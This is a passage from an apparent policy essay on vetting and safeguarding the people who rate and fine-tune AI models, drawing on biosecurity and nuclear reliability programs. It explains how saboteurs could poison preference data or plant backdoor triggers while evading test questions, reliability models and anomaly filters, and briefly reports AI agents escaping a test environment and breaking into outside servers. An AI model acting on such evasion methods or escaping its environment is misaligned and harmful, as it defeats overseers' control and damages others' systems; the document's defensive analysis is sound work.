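The board was more favourable to video cameras and the two-person rule. It called both potentially useful, but wanted each laboratory to decide whether to use them and opposed any federal requirement. Cameras can show who handled a sample and can clear an innocent person, but storing the footage is expensive. The two-person rule is difficult for small laboratories with few approved staff. It can also make the work more dangerous, because someone who feels they are wasting a colleague's time may hurry. A camera could sometimes take the place of the second person.

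The board admitted that nobody can directly gauge whether such measures reduce the insider threat. It suggested looking at intermediate results, such as whether reports about colleagues reflect real problems, and cautioned that having a reporting system does not prove that it works. It also said that anyone who imposes a heavier measure is responsible for showing that it works better than what came before.

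### What the government required

Other officials wanted stricter screening than the board did. A federal panel led jointly by defense and health officials recommended repeating the FBI check every three years and adding some mental health indicators, according to a news report carried by Rutgers New Jersey Medical School. In July 2010 an executive order created another panel, made up of federal experts, to advise on the security of select agents, according to the International Federation of Biosafety Associations' *Culture of Biosecurity Training Materials* (2019).

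New rules in 2012 struck a compromise by creating a top tier, Tier 1, for the agents that pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, including anthrax, Ebola and smallpox. Before giving anyone access to these agents, a laboratory must make its own assessment of the person's suitability, in addition to the FBI check, and it must keep assessing them afterwards. It also has greater duties to monitor staff, report problems and coordinate with safety and security officials, according to ASPR's *Personnel Reliability*, a page from the federal health department's preparedness office. Some facilities go further, with formal programs that may include polygraphs and a review of complete medical records.

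Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of whether the Tier 1 rules have prevented any misuse or driven researchers away. As with nuclear weapons, the absence of another such attack is weak evidence that the rules work. In 2014 the White House asked for a comprehensive review of biological security after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, which screening for malicious insiders would not have prevented.

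### How far the comparison with AI holds

The biologists' fear of losing scarce experts applies to fine-tuning staff and to some red-teamers and expert contractors. It hardly applies to crowd raters, whom a large platform can easily replace. The biologists' remedy also does not suit crowd raters, because it relies on supervisors and colleagues they do not have. The right to step back works differently for them too, since they can stop at any time but lose pay if they do, which gives tired raters a reason to continue.

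Training data is more like pathogens than plutonium. The board thought nuclear-style controls unsuitable partly because microbes grow, so a thief needs only a tiny sample, and an inventory may not show that it is missing. Most select agents also occur in nature, so even perfect laboratory security would leave much of the danger. Similarly, a few hundred poisoned examples can plant a backdoor in a model, and people whom no company pays can influence it through web pages and votes.

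Data is easier to trace than anthrax spores, however. The FBI took almost seven years to settle on Ivins, and scientific evidence alone could not prove that the spores came from his flask. A developer that logs its data properly can match a bad rating to an account in seconds, but if the account was rented, that match won't identify the person who rented it.

First, someone has to notice that the rating is bad. The harm was unmistakable in 2001. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) reports that 22 people developed anthrax within seven weeks. It is harder to notice that a model has begun to slightly favor one company's products. Warning signs are also less useful for identifying a bad rater. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's 2011 list includes laboratory work that does not match the official project.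 An AI laboratory could watch for an engineer running training jobs that belong to no project, but the same check would miss a rater who slants answers while doing the assigned task.

Public money and federal law also support the pathogen rules. The health department is the largest funder of select agent research, every laboratory that holds these agents must register, and violations can bring criminal penalties. A scientist who dislikes the checks cannot avoid them by moving to another American laboratory, whereas an AI engineer may be able to join a competitor that does less vetting. AI companies also cannot search the FBI's databases.

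The most useful practices to borrow for AI laboratory staff are the modest ones, such as calling a former supervisor, giving people a safe way to report a worry, and reviewing a project's risks before it starts. An AI laboratory could review a planned change to training data in the same way. Vendors could also call former supervisors of the expert contractors who write rubrics, but doing this for thousands of short-term raters would cost more than checking a sample of their work.

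The two-person rule suits AI better than biology. Biologists objected on safety grounds to having two people in a room with something dangerous, but a second engineer or rater can check the work from another city. Reynolds (2011), in *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review*, notes that Ivins acknowledged being the sole custodian of the flask. An AI laboratory can arrange its work so that no engineer has sole custody of a dataset.

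## Effects on the workforce and on whose values are taught

The fifth premise of the argument for screening is that its effects on the workforce are tolerable. If a biology laboratory turns away a good scientist, it loses that person's work, but the anthrax it studies stays the same. An AI developer that turns away a rater also loses one of the opinions its model would have learned from, so screening changes the values the model is taught.

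### What a check costs

A background check costs about the same whether the person then works for a week or for ten years. Suppose a basic commercial check costs $50 and a deep investigation costs $5,000, which is close to what US agencies pay for a Top Secret investigation. With some plausible earnings, the cost as a share of pay would be:

| Worker | Earnings | Basic check | Deep investigation |
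|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd rater, 40 hours at $15 | $600 | 8% | 833% |
| Expert contractor, 240 hours at $100 | $24,000 | 0.2% | 21% |
| Fine-tuning engineer, three years at $500,000 | $1.5 million | Under 0.01% | 0.3% |

The wait for an investigation can matter more than the fee. Top Secret investigations have often taken more than six months, and by then the crowd rater would have found other work and the expert's project would be over. A laboratory could hire the engineer and keep her away from training data until the investigation was finished. But if she did nothing useful for six months, the laboratory would pay her $250,000 for that time, 50 times the price of the investigation.

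Crowd platforms are also very large. Outlier has more than 900,000 workers, according to *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, a statement from the Austrian privacy group noyb. Silva, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, cites reports that Google's business was worth $150 million to Outlier's owner, Scale AI, or about 20 percent of its revenue. That implies total revenue of about $750 million. Basic checks on all the workers would cost 6 percent of that revenue, and deep investigations would cost 600 percent. Many of those workers are surely inactive, so a real program would cost less, but deep investigations would still hardly be affordable.

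Vendors might also have to repeat the checks often. Silva found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 data vendors between them, and they move work from one to another. In 2024 Google ended its contract with the vendor Appen, a year after American raters on the project had won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Raters who followed the work to a new vendor would need a new check, unless the vendors shared their results. Since vendors compete on price, they would probably make raters do the paperwork unpaid.

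### Foreign researchers and the June 2026 order

Laboratories can afford to screen their staff, but they have more reason to worry that foreign researchers may choose to work elsewhere. As of July 2023, roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States had come from abroad or studied there, according to a Georgetown University estimate cited by Just Security. At NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences, 38 percent of published researchers had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. Of AI researchers educated in China, 72 percent now work at American institutions.

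A rule about nationality would cover far fewer people than this. Many foreign-born researchers have become citizens or permanent residents, and American export law does not treat either group as "foreign persons". AI companies don't publish figures for their own staff.

The government can impose such a rule suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to release two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models worldwide. It also cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation, but did not settle how it would treat future models.

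The order applied regardless of conduct. A foreign engineer with a spotless record lost access, while a permanent resident would have kept it. The OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room was a permanent resident, so a similar order at OpenAI would not have applied to him.

Just Security argues that laboratories could avoid exclusions like this by vetting individuals. That is a good argument against bans, but vetting would not have satisfied the June order, which required a licence for everyone it covered. Each application for an ordinary export licence covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. The government's policy is to refuse licences that would give Chinese nationals military technical data, so a laboratory may have to exclude them from testing whether a model can help design weapons. This would mostly affect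 red-teamers, and a smaller team is more likely to miss a fault.

Nobody has measured how many AI researchers a careful vetting program would drive away. An engineer who has already accepted strict security at work may find an interview about foreign contacts a minor annoyance. The risk of losing access overnight because of citizenship is a much stronger reason to take a job in another country, and China is recruiting.

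### Which opinions get through the filter

The PRISM dataset, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, is one of the best sources on how preferences differ between people. They recruited 1,500 participants from 75 countries, who held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers. People from different backgrounds tended to raise different subjects, and the ranking of the models depended on whose scores the researchers counted.

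Other datasets show similar differences in judgments of harm. For D3CODE, also from 2024, Aida Davani and colleagues asked more than 4,000 people in 21 countries whether sentences were offensive. Their answers varied a good deal between regions, and their moral values helped explain why. In a 2022 study of raters in the United States, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that conservatives were less likely than others to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic.

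A more recent study by Dalia Ali and colleagues examined how such differences affect trained models. In 2025, they collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them about 28 percent higher on emotional awareness than liberals did. Models fine-tuned on the preferences of different groups behaved differently.

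These are averages, and people in the same group disagree a lot. Tiancheng Hu and Nigel Collier found in 2024 that raters' traits, such as age, race and politics, explained less than 10 percent of the variation in several existing sets of subjective ratings. So a vendor that lost some of its rural raters would not lose every opinion common in the countryside.

Small differences can matter on contested questions. Suppose 1,000 raters come equally from two countries. Sixty percent of raters in the first country prefer answer *a* to answer *b*, compared with 40 percent in the second, so the pool splits evenly and the reward model learns no preference. A background check then clears 90 percent of the raters in the first country but 60 percent in the second, where police records are hard to get. This leaves 750 raters, of whom 60 percent come from the first country, and 52 percent of the remaining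 pool prefers *a*.

The reward model now slightly favours *a*. Fifteen saboteurs would have to switch sides in an evenly split pool of 750 to produce the same result, and the pool probably never contained that many. The check would also tilt the results on every other question on which the two countries differ.

The developer could correct for this by weighting each rating from the second country one and a half times as heavily as one from the first. But this assumes that the people who passed the check think like those who failed it. It also increases the influence of each remaining rater, which is dangerous if only a handful are left. If ten people supply all the ratings from one country, a dishonest rater among them controls about a tenth of that country's share.

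Ratings were hardly representative to begin with, so vetting raters could accidentally make them more representative. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with American opinion polls and found that training on human feedback had moved the models towards the views of liberal, educated and well-off people. This partly matched what OpenAI had reported about its raters.

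OpenAI selected some of its raters partly by their opinions, although its purpose was to get good work. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Long Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, in part by testing how often they agreed with the researchers about which text was sensitive and which answers were better. A candidate who fails such a test may be careless, or may have read every answer closely and disagreed with the researchers.

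Screening raters by how often they agree with the majority selects more for opinion each time a vendor repeats it. Suppose that every three months a vendor drops the tenth of its raters who disagree most often with the majority. The first cut removes most of the people who click at random, along with some sincere dissenters. Later cuts fall mainly on dissenters because few random clickers are left. Each cut also increases the majority's share of the pool, and people with fairly ordinary views become the new outliers.

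A fairer test is to show raters the same pair twice, some days apart and in the opposite order. Someone with unusual views will usually make the same choice both times, while someone clicking at random will do so only half the time. This catches careless raters without penalising anyone for their opinions, but a determined saboteur would pass easily.

### The Mercor breach

To screen people, a company has to collect the sort of information that thieves and spies want. Attackers stole some of this information from the vendor Mercor in March 2026. They had inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used software tool, and used it to enter Mercor's systems between 24 and 30 March and download data, according to the company's letter to affected workers, *Notice of Data Breach* (2026).

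The extent of the Mercor breach is disputed. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by a law firm suing the company, describes allegations that the attackers took about four terabytes of data, including recorded job interviews, facial data, government identity documents, background-check files, bank details, and screenshots from contractors' own computers. Mercor (2026) says that the breach affected sensitive information about only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that it has no evidence of fraudulent use.

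The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that contractors have filed at least seven class actions. One suit alleges that Mercor shared vetting data, including background checks, with its partners in breach of federal rules. Mercor denies the allegations and calls them speculative, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Meta stopped using Mercor after a security review, but Mercor says all the frontier laboratories have since increased their work with it.

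Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, so most of those five million people have probably never done a paid job for it. Any vendor that checks applicants before choosing among them will hold files on many people it never hires. A vendor could reduce the danger by checking only the people it is about to hire, and by deleting their documents after each check and keeping only the result.

If the allegations are right, the breach could also help people get around screening. With someone's passport, face and recorded voice, an impostor has a better chance of passing an online identity check at another vendor. A hostile government could use a file that lists debts and convictions to find people it might be able to pressure. In 2015 the US government disclosed a much larger theft of such files, in which hackers took background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. A start-up is unlikely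 to guard them better than the government did. Fortune (2026) mentioned unconfirmed reports that the Mercor breach had also exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects.

### Life under monitoring

On 27 October 2026 noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the European Union's data protection law. It objects to third-party trackers on the Outlier platform and to the biometric checks that workers must pass to earn money. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that researchers found up to 19 trackers, as well as activity records that could be used to replay a whole work session. Scale AI rejects the allegations. It says that it discloses its practices and that they protect against fraud, keep clients' work confidential and ensure accurate pay. Regulators have not ruled on the complaints.

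On some Outlier projects, software captures a worker's screen about once a minute, according to the company's notice on screen monitoring, as described by Popular AI. The images can include private messages or other browser tabs. Outlier may suspend an account or withhold pay based on an automated detection, in severe cases after a single image. Workers can refuse monitoring, but then they can't do paid sessions on those projects.

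Only some of this monitoring has a good security reason. Repeated face checks are one of the few ways to find out whether a worker has rented their account to someone else. A tracker that sends data to an advertising network does nothing to protect a model, and Outlier could remove it without letting in more impostors.

Research on ordinary workplaces suggests that monitoring has small harms and few benefits. In 2022 Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar pooled data from 70 samples of workers and found that electronic monitoring was associated with slightly more stress, slightly less job satisfaction and slightly more misconduct, and had no measurable link with performance. Daniel Ravid and colleagues also found more stress and no gain in performance that year, but better attitudes among workers whose employers monitored them openly and less invasively.

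The correlation between monitoring and misconduct was 0.09, about as weak as the 0.11 that Van Iddekinge and colleagues found between integrity tests and misconduct reported by other people. If a company used both, resentment of the monitoring could cause much of the misconduct that the tests prevented. The comparison is rough, and some employers may have started monitoring because their staff were already misbehaving.

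Chase Thiel and colleagues gave people a chance to cheat on a task, and those who knew they were being monitored cheated more. The researchers think this is because monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct, and they found that fair treatment weakens the effect. In a 2006 experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, one student chose how much to give another. Most gave less when the recipient had first imposed a small compulsory minimum than when they were left free, and many said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

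Raters who feel distrusted may read less carefully, and this is hard to prevent because a screenshot shows which answers were open but not whether the rater thought about them. Monitoring could therefore catch a few cheats while making many honest ratings slightly worse.

Some of the work is also distressing. Raters and red-teamers read or write descriptions of violence, abuse and suicide so that models learn to handle them. Silva reports that Kenyan data workers complained in 2024 of exposure to harmful content, very low wages and little job security. That year a Kenyan psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated content for Facebook, which is similar work. The diagnoses were evidence in a lawsuit and had no comparison group, so they show that the harm can be severe but not how common it is.

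Under a health review modelled on the nuclear programs, those injuries would count as warning signs. A red-teamer who developed nightmares after months of reading about child abuse would have to report them to the people who decide whether she keeps her job. Many people in her position would keep quiet. Appen says it offers support on demand to people on sensitive projects. That kind of support, with a right to switch tasks at the same pay, would improve reliability more than a medical questionnaire would.

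### When the critic loses access

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three employees who had mishandled sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The three, safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave a different explanation in a public letter to the company's safety oversight groups.

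Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development hub. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

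OpenAI denied this, saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company did not say publicly what information the three had mishandled.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. For example, an employee can break a rule about confidential files because he thinks an outside investigator needs to see them. The three researchers say the dismissals have made colleagues less willing to raise safety concerns, which could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds.

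OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, relays his account of the events before his dismissal. He had written a memo warning that the company's protection against Chinese espionage was weak, and he says the company gave him an official warning for sharing it with the board after a security incident. He also says that, before he was fired, interviewers asked about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company. OpenAI has said that the security concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal. If his account is accurate, someone who wanted stronger defences against spies was questioned about loyalty.

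None of these dismissals came from a formal certification program. Such a program can give employers another way to sideline staff who object, as the case of Richard Levernier shows. Levernier worked in nuclear security for 23 years, and part of his job was to find weaknesses at American nuclear sites. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, he objected that plans for defending the sites assumed attackers would need to escape, which suicide attackers would not. The Energy Department withdrew his security clearance and gave him clerical work.

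Levernier took the case to the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers. After four years, the office ruled that the retaliation was illegal, but it had no power to restore his clearance, so he could not return to nuclear security.

A manager who wants to silence a critic can withdraw the critic's clearance instead of firing them, because a person without access can no longer do the job. The grounds for withdrawal are usually broad enough to cover an awkward colleague. Some of the thousands of people whom the Defense Department's nuclear program removed for poor attitude may just have complained a lot. Rules that resolve doubts in favour of security make the decision hard to overturn.

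An honest official can also mistake a critic for a threat. Researchers who study insider risk list disputes with managers, resentment and contact with outsiders among the warning signs, and whistleblowers often show all three. A log of file transfers would show little difference between a researcher sending evidence to an outside evaluator and Linwei Ding uploading Google's chip designs. A laboratory could use monitoring software to distinguish the two only if it had agreed in advance which outsiders its staff may contact and what they may send.

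### Which protections apply

Levernier's problem was partly legal. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, the Supreme Court held in 1988 that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a clearance decision. A presidential directive in 2012 and a statute in 2014 have since forbidden agencies to revoke clearances as retaliation and created a way to appeal, though appeals still go largely through the agencies themselves. A separate law protects workers at civilian reactors and at Energy Department contractors who report nuclear safety problems.

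Courts would not give a private laboratory's own certification the special deference they give government clearances, so an engineer who lost that certification could sue under ordinary employment law. If AI staff held government clearances, as some proposals suggest, they would face much the same problem as Levernier. A private program would therefore protect dissent better, though it can check less.

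Employees of AI companies had little specific whistleblower protection until recently. In June 2024 current and former staff published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat carried in full. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports, though a company hotline is of limited use to someone whose complaint is about the people who run it.

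California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for handling critical safety risks. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting violations of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

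The law leaves out much of what people who shape AI values might want to report. A hidden bias towards one company's products would hardly count as catastrophic. The law also doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR as recipients of reports, so it may not cover an employee fired over messages to METR unless they also reported the concern to someone on the list.

It also covers only employees, while most raters and expert contractors are officially self-employed. The federal labour law that protects workers who complain together about pay and conditions also excludes the self-employed. Silva cites reports that the vendor GlobalLogic fired raters working on Google's Gemini models in 2025 after they raised concerns about pay and conditions. The European Union's whistleblower directive protects self-employed people and subcontractors' staff, and was due to cover breaches of the EU's AI Act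 from August 2026.

A laboratory could fill some of these gaps itself. It could bar managers from starting a reliability review of anyone who has recently complained about them, and let someone outside that chain of command decide whether to start one. It could also promise to restore access if a complaint of retaliation succeeds, a remedy Levernier never got.

### Protection from pressure and suspicion

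Defenders of vetting argue that it protects the people it examines. Someone who has told a trusted official about a gambling debt or an affair is harder to blackmail over it. A researcher with parents in China is safer if she can report a foreign official's approach to someone who will help her, without fearing for her job. Staff whom an independent body has already cleared may also face fewer rumours based on their nationality when something leaks.

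Coercion was not among the leading motives of recent American spies, according to Herbig, so protection against blackmail probably matters for only a few people. Helping staff matters more, and a laboratory can do much of that without a clearance program. Vetting can reduce suspicion if it covers everyone with access to the training pipeline, because passing is then ordinary, but checking only foreign staff gives their colleagues a reason to suspect them.

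On this evidence, the fifth premise is defensible for fine-tuning staff, because vetting costs little relative to their pay and they can be given a fair hearing. It fails for crowd raters if vetting goes beyond an identity check, because the expense is disproportionate and screening may distort ratings more than saboteurs do. Expert contractors and red-teamers are harder to replace, so a laboratory that wants to vet them should start with the few who work alone on a sensitive subject.

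Just Security proposes that the US government help with the investigations. The government could keep sensitive intelligence to itself and give the laboratory only a recommendation about access. This would also avoid some state rules on employment screening. An engineer's manager would never see her medical history or her family's bank records. But if the government recommended against giving her access, neither she nor the laboratory could check the reasons, and her chance of getting her work back would be little better than Levernier's was.

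## Safeguards that do not depend on trusting the rater

An AI company can have three people rate the same pair of answers and keep the majority choice. One dishonest rater then usually cannot decide the result, and the company does not have to identify that rater. The argument for screening raters holds only if no cheaper safeguard works as well, so it matters how far a company can check the work instead of the person.

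### Several raters on one pair

Suppose 1 percent of raters are corrupt and the company assigns raters to pairs at random. With one rater per pair, 1 percent of the results are corrupt. With three, corrupt raters control a result only if at least two of them land on the same pair. If *p* is the corrupt share, the chance of that is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

For *p* = 0.01, this is about 0.03 percent. The company pays for three times as many ratings and gets about 34 times fewer corrupt results.

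If a rating takes three minutes at $15 an hour, it costs 75 cents. Getting a second and third rating for each of 44,000 comparisons would add $66,000. Investigating 500 raters in depth at $5,000 each would cost $2.5 million. Basic checks at $50 each would cost $25,000, but they would miss nearly everyone who planned to rate dishonestly.

The calculation breaks down if the corrupt raters are more numerous or closer together than the company thinks:

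| Situation, with random assignment | Corrupt results, one rater | Corrupt results, majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of a large pool is corrupt | 1% | 0.03% |
| One person holds 40 of 500 accounts | 8% | 1.8% |
| Two of ten tax lawyers collude | 20% | 6.7% |

If raters pick tasks from a list, someone with three accounts can open the same task with each and decide the result every time. Random assignment from a pool of 500 accounts would put two or more of those three on the same task only about 7 times in 100,000.

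Capping any one person's share of the ratings takes little money or effort, and it works best if the company sets a separate cap for each subject. But a cap on each account does not restrain someone who has 40 accounts, and if only ten lawyers can rate tax questions, the cap for that subject cannot be lower than a tenth of the ratings.

The arithmetic also assumes that honest raters always agree, which is a more serious problem. Suppose honest raters split evenly between *a* and *b*, and the corrupt 1 percent always choose *b*. With one rater per pair, *b* wins 50.5 percent of the time. With a majority of three, it wins 50.75 percent of the time, so adding raters slightly increases the effect of the corruption. Majority voting exaggerates any lean in the pool, including one introduced by saboteurs. A majority of three reduces the saboteurs' influence only on questions where fewer than about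 21 percent of honest raters would choose *b*. The company can avoid the exaggeration by recording a two-to-one vote as two to one, but it then loses the protection.

### Test questions and repeated questions

Vendors can hide questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. Someone who clicks at random has about a 5 percent chance of getting at least eight of ten right. Someone who falsifies one rating in five, and can't tell which questions are tests, has about an 11 percent chance of passing all ten. But a saboteur who lies only about refugees will pass unless some test questions concern refugees, and few questions about refugees have an answer that everyone accepts.

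*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar weakness in comparing raters with an expert. In its model, a person either considers a pair carefully and reports a real preference, or flips a coin. If 70 percent of careful people prefer *a*, two careful people, such as a rater and the expert, will agree only 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a coin-flipper will agree with the expert 50 percent of the time. Telling a careful rater from a coin-flipper, with a 5 percent risk of error each way, would take about 420 pairs.

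Liu and colleagues propose checking raters against themselves instead, by showing them some pairs twice, which catches carelessness but not sabotage. If careful people repeat their own choice 95 percent of the time, fewer than ten repeated pairs would be enough. They also studied how to base pay on such checks. Quadrupling the number of checks cuts the company's loss from imperfect monitoring to a quarter if pay rises steadily with measured quality, but only to a little under half if raters get a single bonus for reaching a set score.

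### Estimating who is reliable

When several people rate each pair, a company can estimate each rater's reliability without knowing any right answers in advance. The standard method is the Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied it to preference data in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*.

The model assumes that each pair has one true answer, which nobody observes. Each rater *j* has a table of probabilities, in which *C*ⱼ(*t*, *k*) is the chance that the rater answers *k* when the truth is *t*. The possible answers are that the first is better, that the second is better, or that they tie. The calculation goes like this:

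1. Guess the true answer to each pair, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and count how often each rater gave each answer. The counts fill in the raters' tables.
3. Use the tables to recalculate how probable each answer is for each pair.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, weighting the counts by those probabilities, until the numbers settle.

In step 3, the probability that the truth is *t* is proportional to

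π(*t*) × *C*₁(*t*, *k*₁) × *C*₂(*t*, *k*₂) × *C*₃(*t*, *k*₃)

where π(*t*) is the share of all pairs whose true answer is *t*, and *k*₁ to *k*₃ are the three votes.

Suppose ties are impossible and the two answers are equally likely at the start. Anna is right 90 percent of the time, and Ben and Carla 60 percent. Anna votes for *a* and the other two for *b*. The odds in favour of *a* are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6), or 4 to 1, so *a* is more likely to be right even though Anna was outvoted.

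A rater who always lies does little harm here, because the model learns to invert that person's votes. A rater who lies selectively does more harm. Suppose someone is right 90 percent of the time on most subjects but only 10 percent of the time on one subject, which makes up 2 percent of the pairs. Their overall accuracy falls only from 90 to about 88 percent, so their votes on that subject keep nearly their full weight.

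Collusion does more damage because the formula multiplies the raters' probabilities, which is valid only if their errors are independent. If one person controls six of the ten accounts that rate a subject, step 1 takes that person's answers as the truth, and the calculation marks the four honest raters as unreliable. A company can reduce this risk by starting from trusted labels, though these are hardest to get on contested subjects. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the model to combine the judgments of two AI classifiers and anchored it with 400 human labels.

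The scores can also mislead a vendor about honest raters. Dawid-Skene has no term for how hard each item is, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out, so someone who happens to get many hard pairs may look careless. A related model, GLAD, adds a difficulty for each item but gives each rater only one ability score, so it cannot represent someone who errs mainly in one direction. In one of Huang and colleagues' datasets, with 227 raters, the lowest scores went mostly to people who had rated very few pairs, so a vendor that dismissed its lowest scorers would have dismissed mostly newcomers.

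Huang and colleagues gave extra weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. The method mostly worked for training better models, and an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on a set of difficult prompts rose from 43.7 to 46.6 percent. They did not test it against raters who were trying to cheat.

### Training that tolerates false ratings

A developer can also leave the bad ratings in and train in a way that limits their influence. Standard preference training does the opposite, because surprising ratings change the model the most.

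Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, designed a method called Hölder-DPO that reverses this. If *P* is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, a false rating's influence in their analysis is proportional to

*P*^γ (1 − *P*)

instead of 1 − *P*. With γ = 2, their usual setting, a choice that the model gave an 88 percent chance pushes about seven times as hard as one it gave a 12 percent chance. The more absurd a rating looks to the model, the closer its influence gets to zero. Fujisawa and colleagues proved that their method has this property and that ordinary DPO and four variants of it do not.

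The proof assumes that fewer than half of the ratings are false, that the model can represent honest preferences exactly, and that a model that has learned those preferences will assign the false ratings very low probability. The last assumption fails on contested questions. If 48 of 100 honest people prefer *b*, a model that has learned their preferences will assign a false vote for *b* a probability of about 48%.

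In the experiments, the researchers reversed 10 to 40 percent of the ratings at random. With 40 percent reversed, a 12-billion-parameter model trained by their method beat the reference answers 65 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for ordinary DPO.

A saboteur, however, would target particular examples. Suppose 1 percent of a dataset concerns refugees and an attacker falsifies 60 percent of those ratings. Only 0.6 percent of the whole dataset is false, but honest ratings are the minority on refugees, so the method could treat them as surprising and discount them instead of the false ones. A backdoor is the extreme case, because every example that contains the trigger is poisoned.

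Another approach lets training ignore a fixed share of the ratings. *RoDiF* (2026) does this for robot controllers, with a guarantee that holds as long as the share of corrupt ratings stays below a limit that the developer has to estimate in advance.

Filters that look for odd data have done poorly. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested several, adapted from work on image recognition, on preference data in which 5 percent of the pairs were poisoned. The poisoned pairs did not stand out in the model's internal representations or cluster by their effect on training. Removing the pairs the model fitted worst missed most of the poison. Removing the pairs it fitted best caught about 60 percent of the poisoned pairs the researchers had chosen for maximum influence, but did badly on poison chosen in other ways.

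One recommended safeguard is to protect the prompts, because an attacker who can only reverse ratings must corrupt far more of the data than one who can also insert a trigger. A company can do this cheaply by recording a digital fingerprint of each prompt before sending it to a vendor, then checking that the prompt comes back unchanged. This check would not detect RankPoison, because its trigger was a word that many prompts already contained.

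### The cost to honest dissenters

Most of these methods treat disagreement as a sign of error. With simple averaging, about 12 percent of the pairs in each of Huang and colleagues' two datasets were tied. Their reliability model raised this to 29 and 32 percent, and they left tied pairs out of training. Fujisawa and colleagues' method marked about a quarter of a widely used Anthropic dataset as mislabelled.

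Some of that was surely noise. In many of the pairs Fujisawa and colleagues removed, both answers gave information that a model should refuse to give, so raters had no good option. Models trained on the cleaned data also scored better. But the scores came from other language models judging general quality, and such scores would hardly drop if a minority's opinions disappeared from the data.

The damage can spread beyond the questions people disagree about. Suppose seven of ten raters share one outlook and three share another. The two groups prefer the same answer on three-quarters of the pairs and opposite answers on the rest, and each rater slips 5 percent of the time. Dawid-Skene treats the larger group's view as the truth, so it estimates that the seven are right 95 percent of the time and the three about 72 percent. A vote's weight is the logarithm of the odds that the rater is right,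 which is 2.9 for each of the seven and 1.0 for each of the three. The three dissenters together therefore count for about as much as one member of the majority, even on questions where the two groups agree.

Other methods preserve the disagreement among raters. The simplest is to train the reward model on vote shares, so that it learns a 60 percent preference from a six-to-four split. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues (2022) built a system that predicts how each rater would judge an item, which lets a developer choose whose predicted votes to count. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer, which distinguishes a divisive answer from a mediocre one. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) learned a separate reward model for each group of raters and trained the main model to do as well as possible for the group it served worst.

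These methods are fairer to minorities, but some would also help a saboteur. Under Chakraborty and colleagues' approach, even a small group can have a large influence. Someone with 40 accounts that all rate alike could pass for a neglected minority whose wishes the model has to meet. A company that wants to preserve unusual opinions therefore has more need than one that just follows the majority to confirm that each opinion comes from a separate, real person.

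### Recording and approving changes by staff

A second engineer can check the work of fine-tuning staff, as a second rater does for raters. Suppose an engineer wants to change the code that calculates rewards. She submits the change with her reasons, and the system does not run it until a colleague approves. The system also records both names, the time and the exact change in a log that neither of them can edit. Banerjee and Aarne recommend approval by more than one person for changes to datasets, updates to the filters that screen data, and the release of a model. The same rule could cover the instructions a model receives.

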